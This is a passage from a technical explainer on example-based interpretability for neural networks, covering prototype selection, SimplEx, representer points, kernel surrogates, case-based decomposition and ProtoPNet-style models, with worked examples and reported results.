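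| ProtoDash, three prototypes | B (1), E (7) and F (10), with weights 0.37, 0.27 and 0.17 |

The average of A, B and C happens to fall on B, but the average of the three cats D, E and F is 7.67, where there is no photograph. The photograph nearest to that point is the dog at 8.

The software can't display an average of embeddings as a picture, so it has to show a nearby real case instead, ideally one from the same cluster. Even when the inputs themselves can be averaged, the result may be hard to interpret. Bien and Tibshirani found that averaged digits were blurrier and less varied than real ones, and they point out that a mixture of hundreds of English words would mean little to a reader. Averages can still classify better than real cases, because they can lie anywhere in the space. A real case is easier to understand, but it has incidental details, such as a collar or a sofa, that the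 rest of its group may lack.

### The size of a neighbourhood

The radius in set cover determines how many prototypes there are. With a radius of 0.5, each of the six cats is its own prototype. With 1.5 there are three prototypes, and with 5.5 there is only C, which covers every cat except F. C is then the prototype for E, although the two are 5 units apart. A corpus needs many prototypes, each for a small region, if they are to resemble everything they cover, because a prototype for a large region is more general and may look quite unlike the case it is supposed to explain.

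Some methods use larger balls in regions that contain only one class. Bien and Tibshirani use the same radius everywhere, because the points in such a region can still vary a lot, and the prototypes should show that variety.

Neighbourhoods can also show how two data sets differ, such as a model's training data and the data it is later used on. Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024), in *What is different between these datasets?*, assign each case to its nearest prototype, then compare the share of each data set's cases in each neighbourhood and their average distance to the prototype.

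One of their examples compares men and women in Adult, a data set from the 1994 US census. They built nine prototypes by combining low, medium and high values of age and education among the men, and used a small decision tree to assign each prototype a high or low income. One prototype is about 40 years old, has 13 years of education and earns at least $50,000. A much larger share of the men than of the women were in its neighbourhood, while average distances to the prototypes were similar for both. This difference would disappear with a single prototype, because everyone would share one neighbourhood, and with thousands of prototypes most neighbourhoods would hold too few people for a meaningful comparison.

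The HELOC data set has credit records for about 12,000 people, with many features for each. Babbar and colleagues split it by an external risk score and used *k*-means centres as prototypes, so each prototype is an average rather than a real applicant. They showed only the four most relevant features of each prototype to keep it readable. With too few features, the neighbourhoods no longer match those based on all the features. One prototype had one satisfactory account, one payment more than 60 days late and no instalment loans. People with scores of 70 or below were less likely to be near it than people with higher scores.

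The distances in both examples come from the data, so neither example describes a classifier. In another case, Babbar and colleagues used a network's latent space, with prototypes learned during training, to compare real and synthetic heart signals. The synthetic data had too few signals near two of the prototypes, which suggested adding more irregular noise to the generator.

### Testing whether prototypes can imitate the model

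If a set of prototypes represents a model well, the prototype nearest to a case should predict the model's output for that case. In *Alike Parts*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) test this by giving each new case the label of its nearest prototype and measuring fidelity, the share of cases in which this label matches the model's prediction.

Their models are random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Two cases are close if the trees often send them to the same final branches. The three selection methods are versions of *k*-medoids. G-KM picks the same number of prototypes for every class, SM-A adds whichever prototype improves the objective most, and A-PETE also determines when to stop. For comparison, the researchers trained three simple models (naive Bayes, logistic regression and a decision tree) to imitate the forest. The table gives the fidelity of each set of prototypes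 and of the best simple model.

| Data set | Best simple model | G-KM | SM-A | A-PETE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple quality | 0.833 | 0.932 | 0.787 | 0.787 |
| Australian rain | 0.932 | 0.956 | 0.893 | 0.930 |
| Breast cancer | 0.947 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Diabetes | 0.890 | 0.909 | 0.883 | 0.903 |
| Passenger satisfaction | 0.913 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.962 |
| Wine quality | 0.705 | 0.798 | 0.769 | 0.760 |

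G-KM beats the best simple model on all six data sets, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the prototypes use a distance taken from the forest, while the simple models have only the original features. High fidelity also means only that the labels agree, so a set of prototypes could match every label and still give a misleading idea of how the forest makes its predictions.

Karolczak and Stefanowski also tried adding a term to the *k*-medoids objective so that different prototypes would depend on different important features. With one way of measuring importance, G-KM's fidelity on wine rose from 0.798 to 0.867, but SM-A's on apples fell from 0.787 to 0.611. The overall improvement was not statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.068), even though they reported the settings that did best on the test data.

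The "alike parts" of the title are the features that matter to the model's prediction for both the new case and its prototype. The display highlights them, which could help with the problem of the two red, round objects. For a patient in the diabetes data, the original method highlighted only glucose. With the extra term, the software chose a different prototype and also highlighted age and a score for family history. The researchers have not yet tested whether this helps people understand predictions.

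### Clustering by what the model used

Two images can have similar embeddings because of features that played little part in the prediction. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, therefore cluster images by how the network used their features. Their method, PCX, works as follows:

1. Treat each neuron in a chosen layer as a concept, such as "feather" or "water".
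2. For every training image of a class, compute each concept's relevance, meaning how much it contributed to the score for that class.
3. Fit a Gaussian mixture to these relevance vectors. This models the class as several overlapping clouds, each with its own centre and shape.
4. Use each centre as a prototype, and display the real image closest to it.

Subtracting a prototype's centre μ from a new image's relevance vector ν shows which concepts the network used more or less than usual. For one flamingo picture, the network relied more on water and less on red than it did for the prototype. The mixture also gives the likelihood of ν, so software can flag unusual predictions.

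Dreyer and colleagues compared relevance with activation, which measures how strongly a neuron responds whether or not the response affects the prediction. They fitted eight prototypes to images from eight related classes, such as different cats, and checked how often a held-out image matched the prototype of its own class. On three networks, the match was correct 56%, 67% and 71% of the time with relevance vectors, and 28%, 40% and 36% with maximum activations. Guessing would give 12.5%. Part of the gap may arise because relevance is always computed for a particular class, while activation is not. They also tested faithfulness more directly by switching off the concepts that mattered most to the nearest prototype and measuring how far the class score fell. Relevance was only slightly better than activation on this test.

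Using more prototypes improved the matching but made the prototypes less stable when the training data changed, and it did not significantly improve faithfulness. The right number also depends on what the developer wants to find. In the "carton" class of ImageNet, the main prototype relied on a Chinese watermark printed across many of the images. Photographs of cats sitting in cartons first appeared as outliers and got their own prototype only when there were more prototypes. *From Concepts to Prototypes* (Lapuschkin, 2024) suggests raising the number step by step to explore such subclasses, but notes that PCX struggles with small data sets.

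### Generating prototypes without data

All these methods need a corpus, which a hospital or bank may be unable to share. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) generates prototypes using only a trained classifier and FLUX, an existing image generator. Each prototype illustrates one visual feature instead of standing for a group of cases.

ProDG first rotates the classifier's latent space so that each dimension (channel) corresponds as far as possible to one visual feature. It measures this by purity, which is a channel's strongest activation divided by the length of the whole feature vector at the same place in the image. ProDG alternates between adjusting the rotation and adjusting the text embeddings that steer the image generator FLUX, so that the generated images activate one channel and few others. To explain a prediction, it finds the channels that added most to the class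 score and shows the images generated for them.

Borycki and colleagues say their method guarantees faithfulness because they reverse the rotation in the last layer, which leaves the predictions exactly the same. But reversing any rotation, even a random one, would do that, so unchanged predictions don't show that a generated picture of a tortoise shell depicts what the channel responds to in real photographs.

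In a user study by Borycki and colleagues, participants chose between an explanation based on strongly activated classes and one based on random classes. They picked the former 73% of the time with ProDG and 57% with EPIC, an earlier method that crops real images. This suggests that ProDG's images are informative about the class, which concerns their plausibility. The images are also limited to what the generator can produce. Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that specialised fields would need their own generators. Medicine is one such field, and access to its data is often restricted.

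## Can a prediction be written as a weighted sum of examples?

A list of nearest neighbours doesn't show how much each one contributes to the prediction, or whether together they account for it. Suppose a model values a house at £300,000, and it values the three nearest houses in its latent space at £340,000, £250,000 and £235,000. Their average is £275,000, and the list doesn't explain the £25,000 difference. Several methods try to solve this problem by giving every example a number, so that the numbers add up to the model's output.

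Most of them rely on the last layer of a standard network being linear. If an embedding is an exact mixture of stored embeddings, its output is the same mixture of their outputs (before any softmax that turns scores into probabilities). This doesn't hold for the inputs, because the earlier layers are not linear. For example, an equal blend of two photographs may not get the average of their scores.

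### Rebuilding an embedding from a corpus

*Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) introduced SimplEx, which fits a weighted sum of corpus embeddings as closely as possible to the input's embedding *h*. Each weight *w*_c must lie between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to 1. The sums that meet these conditions form the convex hull of the corpus embeddings. For three embeddings in two dimensions, the hull is the triangle with those points as corners.

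SimplEx starts with equal weights and adjusts them by gradient descent to minimize the distance ‖*h* − Σ *w*_c *h*_c‖. The remaining distance, called the residual, is zero if *h* lies inside the hull and otherwise measures how far outside *h* lies.

Suppose embeddings have two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the last layer computes 2*a* − *b*. The corpus has three cases.

| Case | Embedding | Output |
|---|---|---|
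| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |

An input at (0.6, 0.4) is in the triangle. SimplEx gives case 1 a weight of 0.6, case 2 a weight of 0.4 and case 3 a weight of 0, which rebuilds the embedding exactly. The same weights give the output: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.8, which equals 2 × 0.6 − 0.4.

An input at (1, 1) is outside the triangle. The closest mixture is half of case 1 and half of case 2, at (0.5, 0.5), which leaves a residual of 0.71. The mixture's output is 0.5 and the true output is 1, an error of 0.5. The error cannot exceed the residual times the length of the last layer's weight vector, which is 0.71 × 2.24 = 1.58 here. The same limit applies to the scores of two neighbours.

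A correct output does not guarantee a good reconstruction, however. For an input at (1, 3), the closest point in the triangle is case 2, and both have an output of −1. The explanation matches the output exactly, but the residual is 2.24, so the input is far from case 2. A display therefore needs to include the residual as well as the weights.

#### More than one set of weights

The weights may not be unique. If the corpus also has a fourth case at (0.5, 0.5), SimplEx could rebuild (0.6, 0.4) from 60% of case 1 and 40% of case 2, or from 20% of case 1 and 80% of case 4. Both are exact, but they would lead a reader to different conclusions about which case matters most.

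Crabbé and colleagues prove that the weights are unique if no corpus embedding is a combination of the others with weights that add up to 1. If each embedding has n numbers, a corpus can meet this condition only if it has at most n + 1 cases. The embeddings in their main experiments had 50 numbers, so the limit was 51 cases. The corpora had 100 and 1,000, so the proof does not apply to them.

#### How precise the mixtures are

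The corpus of 100 came from a network that predicts death from prostate cancer, and the corpus of 1,000 from one that reads handwritten digits. Crabbé and colleagues measured precision with *R*², which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always giving the average. SimplEx scored close to 1 for both embeddings and outputs with only about five examples.

The SimplEx paper compared its method with averages of the *K* nearest embeddings, an idea taken from Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, although that method counts the neighbours' labels and doesn't reconstruct embeddings. The averages improved up to a small *K* and then got worse, because they gave weight to irrelevant examples that SimplEx could set to zero. SimplEx was almost certain to do at least as well in latent space, because an average of neighbours is itself a mixture and SimplEx searches for the closest mixture.

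The residual can help flag examples that differ from those in the corpus. Crabbé and colleagues trained a cancer model on American patients, then ranked a mix of 100 American and 100 British patients by how badly a corpus of American patients reconstructed them, worst first. British patients, who were generally older and at earlier stages of the disease, tended to come first, and SimplEx separated the groups better than the neighbour averages. When they repeated the test with letters mixed into digits, the methods did about equally well.

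#### Choosing the corpus

With SimplEx, doctors can use patients they know as the corpus. In one case, the model was wrong about a British patient. With the American corpus, SimplEx returned very similar patients whom the model had classified correctly, but with the British corpus, the most heavily weighted patient was one the model had misclassified. An American doctor would therefore have trusted a prediction that a British doctor would have doubted. SimplEx describes where an input lies relative to a chosen set of cases, which need not come from the model's training data.

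### Which features of the examples matter

SimplEx also divides each example's weight among its features, which could help with the two red, round objects described earlier. It first needs a baseline input, such as a black image or an average patient. It then moves in a straight line from the baseline *x*⁰ to the corpus example *x*^c and adds up how much each feature *i* shifts the embedding *g*(*x*) along the way:

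*j*_i^c = (*x*_i^c − *x*_i^0) ∫₀¹ ∂*g*/∂*x*_i d*t*

Crabbé and colleagues call this vector the integrated Jacobian. To turn it into a single number, they measure how far it points from the baseline's embedding *h*⁰ towards the input's:

*p*_i^c = ⟨*h* − *h*⁰, *j*_i^c⟩ / ‖*h* − *h*⁰‖²

If the reconstruction is exact, the products *w*_c *p*_i^c add up to 1 over all features and examples. Suppose the embedding (*a*, *b*) is the two input features and the baseline is (0, 0). For the input at (0.6, 0.4), feature *a* of case 1 accounts for 69% of the shift from the baseline, and feature *b* of case 2 for the other 31%.

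To test these numbers, Crabbé and colleagues blacked out the most important pixels in every corpus digit and measured how much the residual grew. With few pixels removed, the residual grew more than it did when they chose pixels by Integrated Gradients, an established method that scores pixels by their effect on the output. With many pixels removed, there was no difference between the methods.

*NObSP* also relies on the linear last layer, but it divides the score among features before looking for examples. In an image network, the features are channels, each of which detects a visual pattern. Each image gets a vector of the channels' contributions to the score of its predicted class, and two images are compared by the cosine between their vectors. Two images are therefore similar if the same channels raised and lowered their scores.

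The test of this similarity used 100,000 training images from 200 classes. On average, 71.3% of an image's eight nearest neighbours had the label that the model predicted for it, compared with 65.4% for ordinary embeddings. Part of the gain probably comes from how the vectors are constructed. They depend on the predicted class, so they tend to group images with the same prediction, whether or not it is correct. In one case, the network classified a picket fence as a space heater with 90% confidence. All four neighbours shown were space heaters, whose grids resemble the slats of a fence. The neighbours found with ordinary embeddings included two picket fences, which would have given the user a reason to doubt the prediction.

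### Weights that come from training

Representer points, which Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, introduced, are training cases whose weights follow from the way the network learned. The method has two conditions. The training objective must include a penalty λ‖Θ‖² on the last layer's weights Θ, with λ above zero, and training must have reached a stationary point, where the gradient of the objective is zero. The score of a new input *x* for a given class is then exactly

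Φ(*x*) = Σ_i α_i (*f*_i · *f*_x), with α_i = −(1/2λ*n*) ∂*L*_i/∂Φ_i

where *f* is an embedding, *L*_i is the loss on training case *i*, Φ_i is that case's score, and *n* is the number of training cases.

The proof is short. At a stationary point, the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel out:

(1/*n*) Σ_i ∂*L*_i/∂Θ + 2λΘ = 0

Solving for Θ gives Θ = Σ α_i *f*_i, so the last layer's weights are a weighted sum of training embeddings. Multiplying Θ by the new embedding gives the formula.

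With the usual loss for classification, α_i is (*y*_i − *p*_i)/(2λ*n*). Here *y*_i is 1 if training case *i* has the label in question and 0 if not, and *p*_i is the probability the network gives that label. The table shows three invented training cases and their contributions to a new photograph's "cat" score, with λ and *n* chosen so that 2λ*n* is 1.

| Training case | Probability of "cat" | α | Dot product with the new photograph | Contribution |
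|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 0.99 | 0.01 | 12 | 0.12 |
| Unusual cat | 0.80 | 0.20 | 10 | 2.00 |
| Dog | 0.30 | −0.30 | 6 | −1.80 |

The typical cat has the highest dot product but contributes almost nothing, because the network already classifies it almost perfectly. A search by similarity alone would have ranked it first. The dog's contribution is negative because it resembles the new photograph but has a different label. Yeh and colleagues call examples with negative contributions inhibitory and those with positive contributions excitatory.

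Inhibitory cases can suggest why a model did not choose the right answer. One network trained on animal photographs misclassified 12 of 181 test images of antelopes as deer. The same four training images were among the most inhibitory for all 12. Each showed antelopes but was labelled as another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant. Yeh and colleagues infer that the network had learned to suppress "antelope" when small antelopes appear with larger animals. They did not test this by relabelling the four images and retraining the network. The repetition is also weaker evidence than it seems, because α is the same for every input, so a badly fitted training image tends to rank highly for many of them.

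#### When the conditions fail

Many networks do not meet the two conditions. For an already trained network, Yeh and colleagues train a new last layer, with the penalty, to reproduce the old one's outputs. On a network for small colour photographs, this took less than a minute, and the new outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the originals. However, the weights then depend on the gap between the old and new outputs, not the gap between the predictions and the labels.

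Crabbé and colleagues applied the representer formula to their own networks without this step and got an *R*² of about −7 on digits and −66 million on prostate cancer, far worse than always guessing the average. The formula assumes that the sum covers the whole training set and that the network has reached a stationary point. They used only the corpus, and their networks had probably not reached a stationary point. The cancer result may have been so much worse because of the smaller penalty, λ. The formula divides by 2λ, which multiplies any error by 50,000 for the cancer network, where λ is 0.00001, but only by 5 for the digit network.

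The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that representer points use only the final layer's embeddings, and that the method could be called built-in rather than post hoc because it needs a particular training set-up. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* (2023) extends the idea to other kinds of penalty, which require projecting both embeddings into a smaller space before comparing them.

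#### A general form

Many other methods multiply a fixed weight for each training case by its similarity to the input. In *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023) start from conditions that a training case's contribution to a prediction should meet. For example, a case with no effect on its own prediction should have none on any other. They prove that five such conditions allow only contributions of the form α_i *K*(*x*_i, *x*), where α_i is the fixed weight and the kernel *K* measures similarity. Representer points and influence functions both have this form.

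Another condition is that the contributions add up to the prediction. They can do so exactly only if the model's function can be built from the chosen kernel and the training cases. Otherwise, the sum describes the closest function that can be built from them. Even when the sum is exact, more than one set of weights may give the same predictions. If two training photographs have identical embeddings, only the total of their weights affects any prediction, so weights of 0.5 and 0.5 work as well as 1 and 0. Tsai and colleagues use the gradient of the loss to choose one set of weights.

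### Fitting a second model to stand in for the network

A kernel surrogate is a separate model that predicts by adding up similarities to the training cases. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, train one on the same data as the network and then measure how closely the two agree. The surrogate's score for class *c* is

Σ_i *W*_{c,i} κ(*x*, *x*_i) + *b*_c

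where κ is the similarity and *W* and *b* are learned. The contribution of training case *i* is its term in the sum plus an equal share of *b*_c, so all the contributions add up to the surrogate's score. They add up to the network's score only as far as the surrogate imitates it.

Engel and colleagues got the most consistent agreement from a similarity they call the trace neural tangent kernel. It is the cosine between two inputs' gradients with respect to all the network's weights. Unlike the gradient cosine that Hanawa and colleagues recommend, it uses gradients of the class scores instead of the loss, so it needs no labels for new inputs.

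Kendall's τ measures agreement between the two models by comparing how they rank inputs by the probability of the correct class. A value of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table gives results for an image classifier and a language model that judges whether sentences are acceptable English.

| Similarity based on | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
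| Gradients of the class scores | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Embeddings from several layers | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Last-layer embeddings | 0.63 | 0.52 |

A τ of 0.78 means the surrogate and the network order about 89% of pairs of inputs the same way, and 0.52 means about 76%. Every surrogate compared on these two tasks had a test accuracy within about 0.6 percentage points of the network's, so similar accuracy is poor evidence that a surrogate reflects the network. Computing the gradients is also slow. It took 389 hours for the image classifier, although a compressed version took about an hour and reached a τ of 0.74.

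The last-layer similarity also did badly at tracing tampered data. Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the training images and gave them all the same false label. They flagged a test image as tampered if at least three of its five most similar training images had been tampered with. Fewer than 2% of the images flagged using last-layer embeddings had been tampered with, compared with more than 99% for each of the other similarities.

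#### A few examples are a small part of the sum

In every case that Engel and colleagues plotted, the score came from small contributions by many training images. They conclude that showing only the highest-ranked images may be misleading.

The pattern depends partly on the choice of similarity measure. Cosine similarity spreads the weight more evenly than the same gradients without rescaling, as the paper acknowledges. But the version without rescaling agreed less well with the network (0.66 for the image classifier and 0.5 for the language model), so its shorter list of important images is less faithful.

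SimplEx needs only about five examples for a good reconstruction because they just have to be sufficient to rebuild one embedding, whereas a surrogate has to use one fixed set of weights for every input.

### Do networks decide as case-based decision theory describes?

In 1995, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed that people choose between actions by recalling how each turned out in similar past cases. In their theory, the value of action *a* in situation *x* is

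*U*(*x*, *a*) = Σ_i ω_i(*x*) *r*_i(*a*)

where *r*_i(*a*) is the return from action *a* in case *i*, and ω_i(*x*) is the relevance of that case. Relevance can be zero but never negative. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, investigate whether a trained network's decisions can take the same form.

They keep the network's last hidden layer φ fixed and fit a linear model that predicts the return of each action from it. This fitted model can be rewritten as

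*Q̂*(*x*, *a*) = Σ_i α_i(*x*) *r*_i(*a*), with α_i(*x*) = φ(*x*_i)ᵀ *G*⁻¹ φ(*x*)

where *G* is the sum of φ(*x*_i)φ(*x*_i)ᵀ over the training cases. (In the experiments, they add a small constant to the diagonal of *G* for stability.) The weights α_i are the same for every action. A case therefore adds α_i(*x*) × (*r*_i(*a*) − *r*_i(*b*)) to the preference for *a* over *b*, and the sign of this product shows which action the case supports.

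The sum is exact for the fitted model, but the fitted model only approximates the network. The fitted model and the network chose the same action for 99.2% of inputs in an electricity bidding task, 98.3% in a loan approval task based on census data, and 95.3% in a credit limit task. Yan and colleagues prove that the choices must match whenever the fitted model's top score exceeds its second-highest by more than twice its largest error on any action's score. This condition held for 80% to 96% of the inputs, depending on the task.

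#### A test with known answers

To check individual contributions, Yan and colleagues built an artificial task in which a rule based on 20 remembered cases set the returns, and trained networks on 500 examples of it. They defined each training example's reference contribution as its similarity to the input multiplied by the difference in returns between the two best actions. The table compares the scores from four methods with this reference.

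| Score | Correlation with the reference | Overlap of the top 30 cases | Top 30 with the correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case decomposition | 0.600 | 0.390 | 83% |
| Influence functions | −0.023 | 0.124 | 50% |
| Representer-style | 0.026 | 0.043 | 40% |
| Gradient product | −0.026 | 0.043 | 61% |

The decomposition clearly did best, but the reference favours it because both multiply a measure of relevance by a difference in returns. The other three methods multiply similarity by the fitted model's error on each example, because they are designed to estimate what the example changed during training. Yan and colleagues say that the comparison does not make their method a general tool for tracing the effects of training data. Even on a task designed to be case-based, a correlation of 0.600 leaves much of the variation in the reference unexplained.

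#### The same choice for different reasons

The bidding task used real electricity demand from 2017, but Yan and colleagues constructed the prices and returns. A network and an explicit case-based model each chose one of three bids. The case-based model compared the bids by their returns in the 50 most similar past situations.

The network and the case-based model chose the same bid for 95.9% of inputs. But for the bid labelled "aggressive", the correlation between the network's scores and the case-based model's support was only 0.112. Two models can make the same choice while scoring one of the options quite differently, so matching decisions are weak evidence that a network weighs cases as the theory describes.

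Yan and colleagues then decomposed the decisions for 250 bidding inputs. Every decomposition had negative weights, and on average 44% of the weights were negative. These weights can't be relevance in the theory's sense, because relevance can't be negative. Setting the negative weights to zero might have been a reasonable approximation, but the upper bound on the resulting error was typically 54 times the winning margin, too large to show whether it was.

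### Why a valid sum need not mean reasoning by cases

Negative weights do not prove that a network ignores cases either, because they can come from the method used to calculate the weights. Suppose the training embeddings are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and a new input is at (1, 0), the same point as the first case. A weight of 1 on the first case and 0 on the others reproduces the input exactly. But the formula in Yan and colleagues gives the weights with the smallest sum of squares, ⅔, −⅓ and ⅓, which also reproduce it exactly. In their artificial task, where a case-based rule generated the data, every tested input had at least one negative weight.

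Even a sum with only positive weights would not show that the model computes its prediction from the examples. In the SimplEx example, the last layer computes 2*a* − *b* from two stored numbers, 2 and −1. The three corpus cases are not part of this calculation, and replacing them would change the explanation but not the output. Representer points come closer to describing the model, because under their conditions the last layer's weights are a sum of training embeddings. But the formula takes those embeddings as given, although every training case also helped shape them through the earlier layers.

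A decomposition is also possible for any set of embeddings, including those of an untrained network with random weights. When Yan and colleagues tried this on the artificial task, the sum was still exact for the fitted model, but that model reproduced the trained network's scores worse than a constant guess would (an *R*² of −0.67, against 0.9998 with the trained embeddings). The terms add up because of algebra, whatever the embeddings, but the good fit is evidence that the trained embeddings contain the information needed for the decision.

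The cases at the top of the list can even favour the losing option when added together. For one bidding decision, Yan and colleagues list three cases that favoured the low bid and three that favoured the medium bid. Together, the six contribute −0.70 to the low bid's lead, so a reader would expect the medium bid to win. But the low bid won by 7.99, because the thousands of unlisted cases contributed 8.70. In the artificial task, they removed the ten cases that most supported each decision and refitted the linear model. The winning margin fell by about 0.2% on average, not clearly more than when they removed ten cases at random.

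## What changes when the model itself decides by comparing with examples?

The weighted sums in the previous section describe predictions that the networks made without any examples. A designer can instead build a network that must compare its input with examples to produce an output. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) argue for this approach in *This Looks Like That*, objecting that explanations produced after training don't show how a network reached its decision. In their network, ProtoPNet, the user sees the same comparisons that produced the class scores. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, define this family as networks that produce an explanation together with each prediction and can be trained as a whole with ordinary gradient-based methods.

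Deciding by comparison with examples still does not explain why two cases have similar embeddings, because the model usually computes those embeddings with the same kind of layers as an ordinary network.

### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

ProtoPNet compares parts of images instead of whole images. Chen and colleagues tested it mainly on photographs of 200 bird species. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

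1. An ordinary image network, without its final classifier, turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors. Each vector represents one patch of the image.
2. ProtoPNet has ten learned prototype vectors for each species, or 2,000 in all. It measures the squared distance from each prototype to each of the 49 patches.
3. It converts the distances to similarity scores and keeps only the highest score for each prototype. This is called max pooling.
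4. A linear layer multiplies the 2,000 scores by weights and adds them up, which gives one total per species. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

The similarity score for a prototype *p* is

*g*_p = max_z log[(‖*z* − *p*‖² + 1) / (‖*z* − *p*‖² + ε)]

where *z* ranges over the patches and ε is a small number that keeps the score finite when a patch matches the prototype exactly. If ε is 0.0001, squared distances of 0, 0.01, 1 and 10 give scores of 9.2, 4.6, 0.69 and 0.10. One close match therefore outweighs dozens of poor ones.

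In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.5 against a prototypical head of that species, and the wing scored 4.4 against a prototypical wing. With weights of 1, the two matches add 10.9 to the species' total. The user sees each matched patch and its score beside the training image that the prototype came from.

In the first of three training stages, gradient descent adjusts the image network and the prototypes, while the final layer's weights stay at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and any other species. Two extra terms in the training objective shape the latent space. One pulls at least one patch of each image towards a prototype of the image's species, and the other pushes patches away from prototypes of other species.

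In the second stage, called projection, the software replaces every prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of the same species. Before projection, a prototype is a point in latent space that may not match any real image, like the averages that *k*-means produces. Afterwards, it is exactly the embedding of a real patch, which the software can display.

The third stage adjusts the final weights and pushes those linking each prototype to species other than its own towards zero. This removes most reasoning of the form "it is a sparrow because it has no woodpecker's head".

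Projection changes the model, so it could change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only a little and the gap between the top two totals is at least 2*m* log[(1 + δ)(2 − δ)]. Here *m* is the number of prototypes per class, and δ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how far the prototypes may move. The expression inside the logarithm is always above 2, so with ten prototypes per class the theorem applies only if the gap is at least 13.9, however small the movement. Predictions with smaller gaps may also stay the same, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

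The survey *This looks like what?* (2025) lists three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable. Its final layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two, but the third depends on what the network learns, and most later fixes to ProtoPNet address it.

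### The cost in accuracy

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard image networks and compared each version with the same network unmodified. The table gives accuracy on bird photographs cropped to the bird.

| Image network | Ordinary version | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
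| DenseNet161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

ProtoPNet raised the accuracy of the two weakest networks and lowered that of the others by up to 3.5 percentage points. Adding the totals of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but the combined model has 30 prototypes per species to inspect instead of ten. On uncropped photographs, three single ProtoPNets scored between 72.7% and 75.7%, and their combination scored 80.8%. The most accurate other model in the comparison, which highlights parts of the image but shows no examples, reached 86.5%.

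### Prototypes that repeat one another

Ten prototypes per species are useful only if they represent different things. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows a species for which six of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes represented nearly identical wing patterns. With duplicates like these, an explanation can list several matches that are one piece of evidence counted several times. For the American goldfinch, five of the ten prototypes were on the background.

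Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, attribute the similarity between a class's prototypes to the training objective. A classifier's loss keeps falling as images of the same class become more alike in latent space. Late in training, their embeddings converge towards their average, an effect called neural collapse. If all the patches of a species had the same embedding, all ten of its prototypes would too. This is an idealised limit, but it explains why a mild penalty for similar prototypes may not be enough to keep them apart.

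Their method, AMP, makes full collapse impossible. It requires the prototypes of a class to have length 1 and to be at right angles to one another, so no two can be the same. The score for a class is

Σ_k σ_k max_f (*u*_k · *f*)²

where *u*_k is a prototype, *f* ranges over the patches and σ_k is a learned weight of zero or more. Training sets the weights of unneeded prototypes to exactly zero. Most bird photographs activate three prototypes, and most photographs of cars activate four.

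Prototypes at right angles to each other can still respond to the same body part. For example, a patch at (0.7, 0.7) scores 0.49 against both the prototype at (1, 0) and the one at (0, 1). Jia and colleagues therefore add one penalty for responses that spread over the image and another for responses that overlap.

With a ResNet50 network, AMP classified 88.4% of birds correctly, compared with 84.0% for ProtoPNet and 85.1% for the ordinary network. Removing the right-angle rule reduced AMP's accuracy to 85.2% and reduced a score for how consistently each prototype lands on the same body part from 76.8 to 65.0. Removing the overlap penalty reduced that score only to 74.6.

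However, AMP omits ProtoPNet's projection step. Its prototypes are directions in latent space, and after training the software searches for the training patch that responds most strongly to each one. The training patch shown to the user is therefore not part of the model's computation, although the score beside it is.

Lin and Wright's method, DAPL, adds an attention layer with ten heads. Each head produces its own version of the patch vectors and is paired with one prototype per species. The method also penalises prototypes that respond to the background, which requires an outline of the bird in the training images.

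Lin and Wright propose two measures that run from 0 to 1. Coverage is high when most prototypes fall on a labelled body part and most parts have a prototype. Diversity is high when prototypes overlap little and are spread evenly over the parts. PixPNet in the table is another successor to ProtoPNet and ties its prototypes more closely to individual pixels.

| Method | Accuracy | Coverage | Diversity |
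|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 76.1% | 0.443 | 0.152 |
| PixPNet | 76.7% | 0.250 | 0.450 |
| DAPL | 81.6% | 0.589 | 0.277 |
| DAPL with background penalty | 81.7% | 0.596 | 0.427 |

PixPNet's prototypes are the most varied but cover the labelled parts worst, so diversity is not enough on its own. More than half of DAPL's gain in diversity over ProtoPNet came from the background penalty rather than the paired heads. Accuracy was highest, at 82.0%, when the penalty allowed 20% to 25% of a prototype's response to fall on the background, and much stricter limits reduced accuracy.

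The attention layer also makes the explanation harder to interpret. Attention can mix information from the whole image into every position, so a vector at the wing may also contain information about the beak. The highlighted patch shows where the match occurred, but the matched information may have come from elsewhere in the image. Even without attention, a position in a deep network's grid corresponds only loosely to a region of the photograph.

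### Prototypes that are never the nearest

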